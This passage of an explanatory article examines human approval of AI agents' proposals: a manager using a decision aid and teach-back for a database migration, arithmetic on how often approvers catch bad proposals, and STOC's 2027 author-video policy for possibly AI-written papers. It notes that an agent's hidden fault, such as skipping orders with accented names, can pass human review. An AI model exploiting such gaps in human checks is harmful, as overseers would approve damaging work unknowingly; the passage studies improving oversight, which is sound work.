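| Monthly cost afterward | $400 | $400 | $900 |
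| Going back to the old database | Easy until the shop reopens | Easy at every stage | Not needed |

The aid also gives the source of the numbers. The estimated risk of losing orders on Sunday night is based on 200 similar moves, 4 of which lost some orders. With so few losses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 5 in 100. The aid ends with a question for the manager about whether a day's closure would be worse for the shop than paying for five more days of the engineer's time.

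She prefers Sunday night. The engineer asks her to explain the plan as she would to the shop's owner, including what she would do if something went wrong. She says the shop will close for three hours and they can always go back to the old database if customers complain.

The engineer tells her that she is right about the closure, but that going back gets harder once the shop reopens. New orders will then go only into the new database, so returning to the old one on Tuesday would leave out Monday's orders. Then he asks about a case the aid doesn't cover: "On Monday afternoon, the discount codes stop working. What can we do?" She answers that they could repair the codes, or go back and enter Monday's orders by hand. After thinking about that, she decides to move in stages.

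The aid stated the limit on going back, but she had missed what it meant for her. Teach-back revealed the mistake, and correcting it changed her choice.

Neither tool would find a fault in the agent's program. Suppose the program skips every order from a customer whose name has an accented letter. The manager could answer every question correctly and still approve the plan. To catch the fault, the engineer would have to run the program on a copy of the database and compare the number of orders before and after. He could then add the result to the aid, giving the manager a consequence she could act on without reading the code.

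### How much a better catch rate would help

Invented rates show what the tools could achieve if they did help people catch bad proposals. Suppose that an approver sees 1,000 proposals, that 5% are bad, and that she refuses 10% of the good ones by mistake. She then approves 855 of the 950 good proposals. If she catches half of the 50 bad ones, the share of bad proposals among those she approves is:

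25 / (25 + 855) ≈ 2.8%

If she catches 67%, it is:

16.5 / (16.5 + 855) ≈ 1.9%

The table also includes two lower catch rates. At the first, 10%, she refuses good and bad proposals equally often. The second, 13.6%, is the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers refused dangerous commands.

| Bad proposals caught | Bad proposals approved | Bad share of approved proposals | Good proposals refused per bad one caught |
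|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 5.0% | 19 |
| 13.6% | 43 | 4.8% | 14 |
| 50% | 25 | 2.8% | 3.8 |
| 67% | 16.5 | 1.9% | 2.8 |

Raising the catch rate from 50% to 67% cuts the number of bad approvals by about a third. But checking also blocks good proposals. At a 50% catch rate, the approver refuses 3.8 good proposals for each bad one she stops, so checking is worthwhile only if a bad proposal does at least 3.8 times as much harm as a good one does good. If an aid raised the catch rate to 67% but also scared her into refusing 20% of good proposals, 2.1% of the proposals she approved would be bad, and she would refuse 190 good ones instead of 95.

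No trial shows that a decision aid would move the catch rate from 50% to 67%. A 12-point gain on a knowledge test could produce a much smaller change, or none if the flaws are hidden.

Even a large improvement wouldn't protect someone who approves many proposals. If each approved proposal has an independent 2.8% chance of being bad, the chance that at least one of 100 is bad is about 94%. At 1.9%, it is still about 85%. Fifteen minutes of teach-back on each of the 1,000 proposals would take 250 hours, more than six working weeks. A company would have to reserve teach-back for the few decisions that could do serious or irreversible harm.

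### Authors who must explain their papers

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is already using a comprehension check for work that AI may have produced. Each paper for its 2027 meeting needs a video in which an author explains it for 20 to 30 minutes. STOC requires this because, according to its *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field.

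Like someone who approves an AI proposal, an author who submits such a paper vouches for work she may not have done herself. STOC's *Call for Papers* requires all listed authors to be human and makes them responsible for the submission.

Authors may use AI to prepare their slides, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a listed author to give the talk and appear on screen. The talk should cover the problem, the main results, the ideas behind the proofs, and how the authors overcame the main difficulties. STOC treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

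*The STOC Video* (Huiberts, 2026) reports that STOC has asked authors for recorded talks since 2020, originally because of the pandemic. Reviewers can now use the recordings to judge whether the authors understand their own work.

The check's strengths are that authors have to produce an explanation instead of recognizing the right answer, the people judging it know the field, and the time required is manageable. STOC's public list has 1,665 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years. Watching every video once would take 555 to 833 hours, or about six to eight hours for each of the 99 program committee members.

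A recorded talk lacks the part of teach-back that finds and corrects mistakes. Reviewers can't ask follow-up questions, so an author could rehearse a script written by AI and leave out whatever she doesn't understand. A good talk also doesn't show that the proof is correct, which reviewers still have to judge from the paper.

STOC describes the new policies as experiments and will tell authors its decisions on February 1, 2027. Because the rule applies to every paper, the conference can't compare authors who made a video with similar authors who didn't. It could learn more by asking a random sample of authors a few live questions about their proofs. It could then check whether reviewers who had seen only the videos could predict which authors would answer well.
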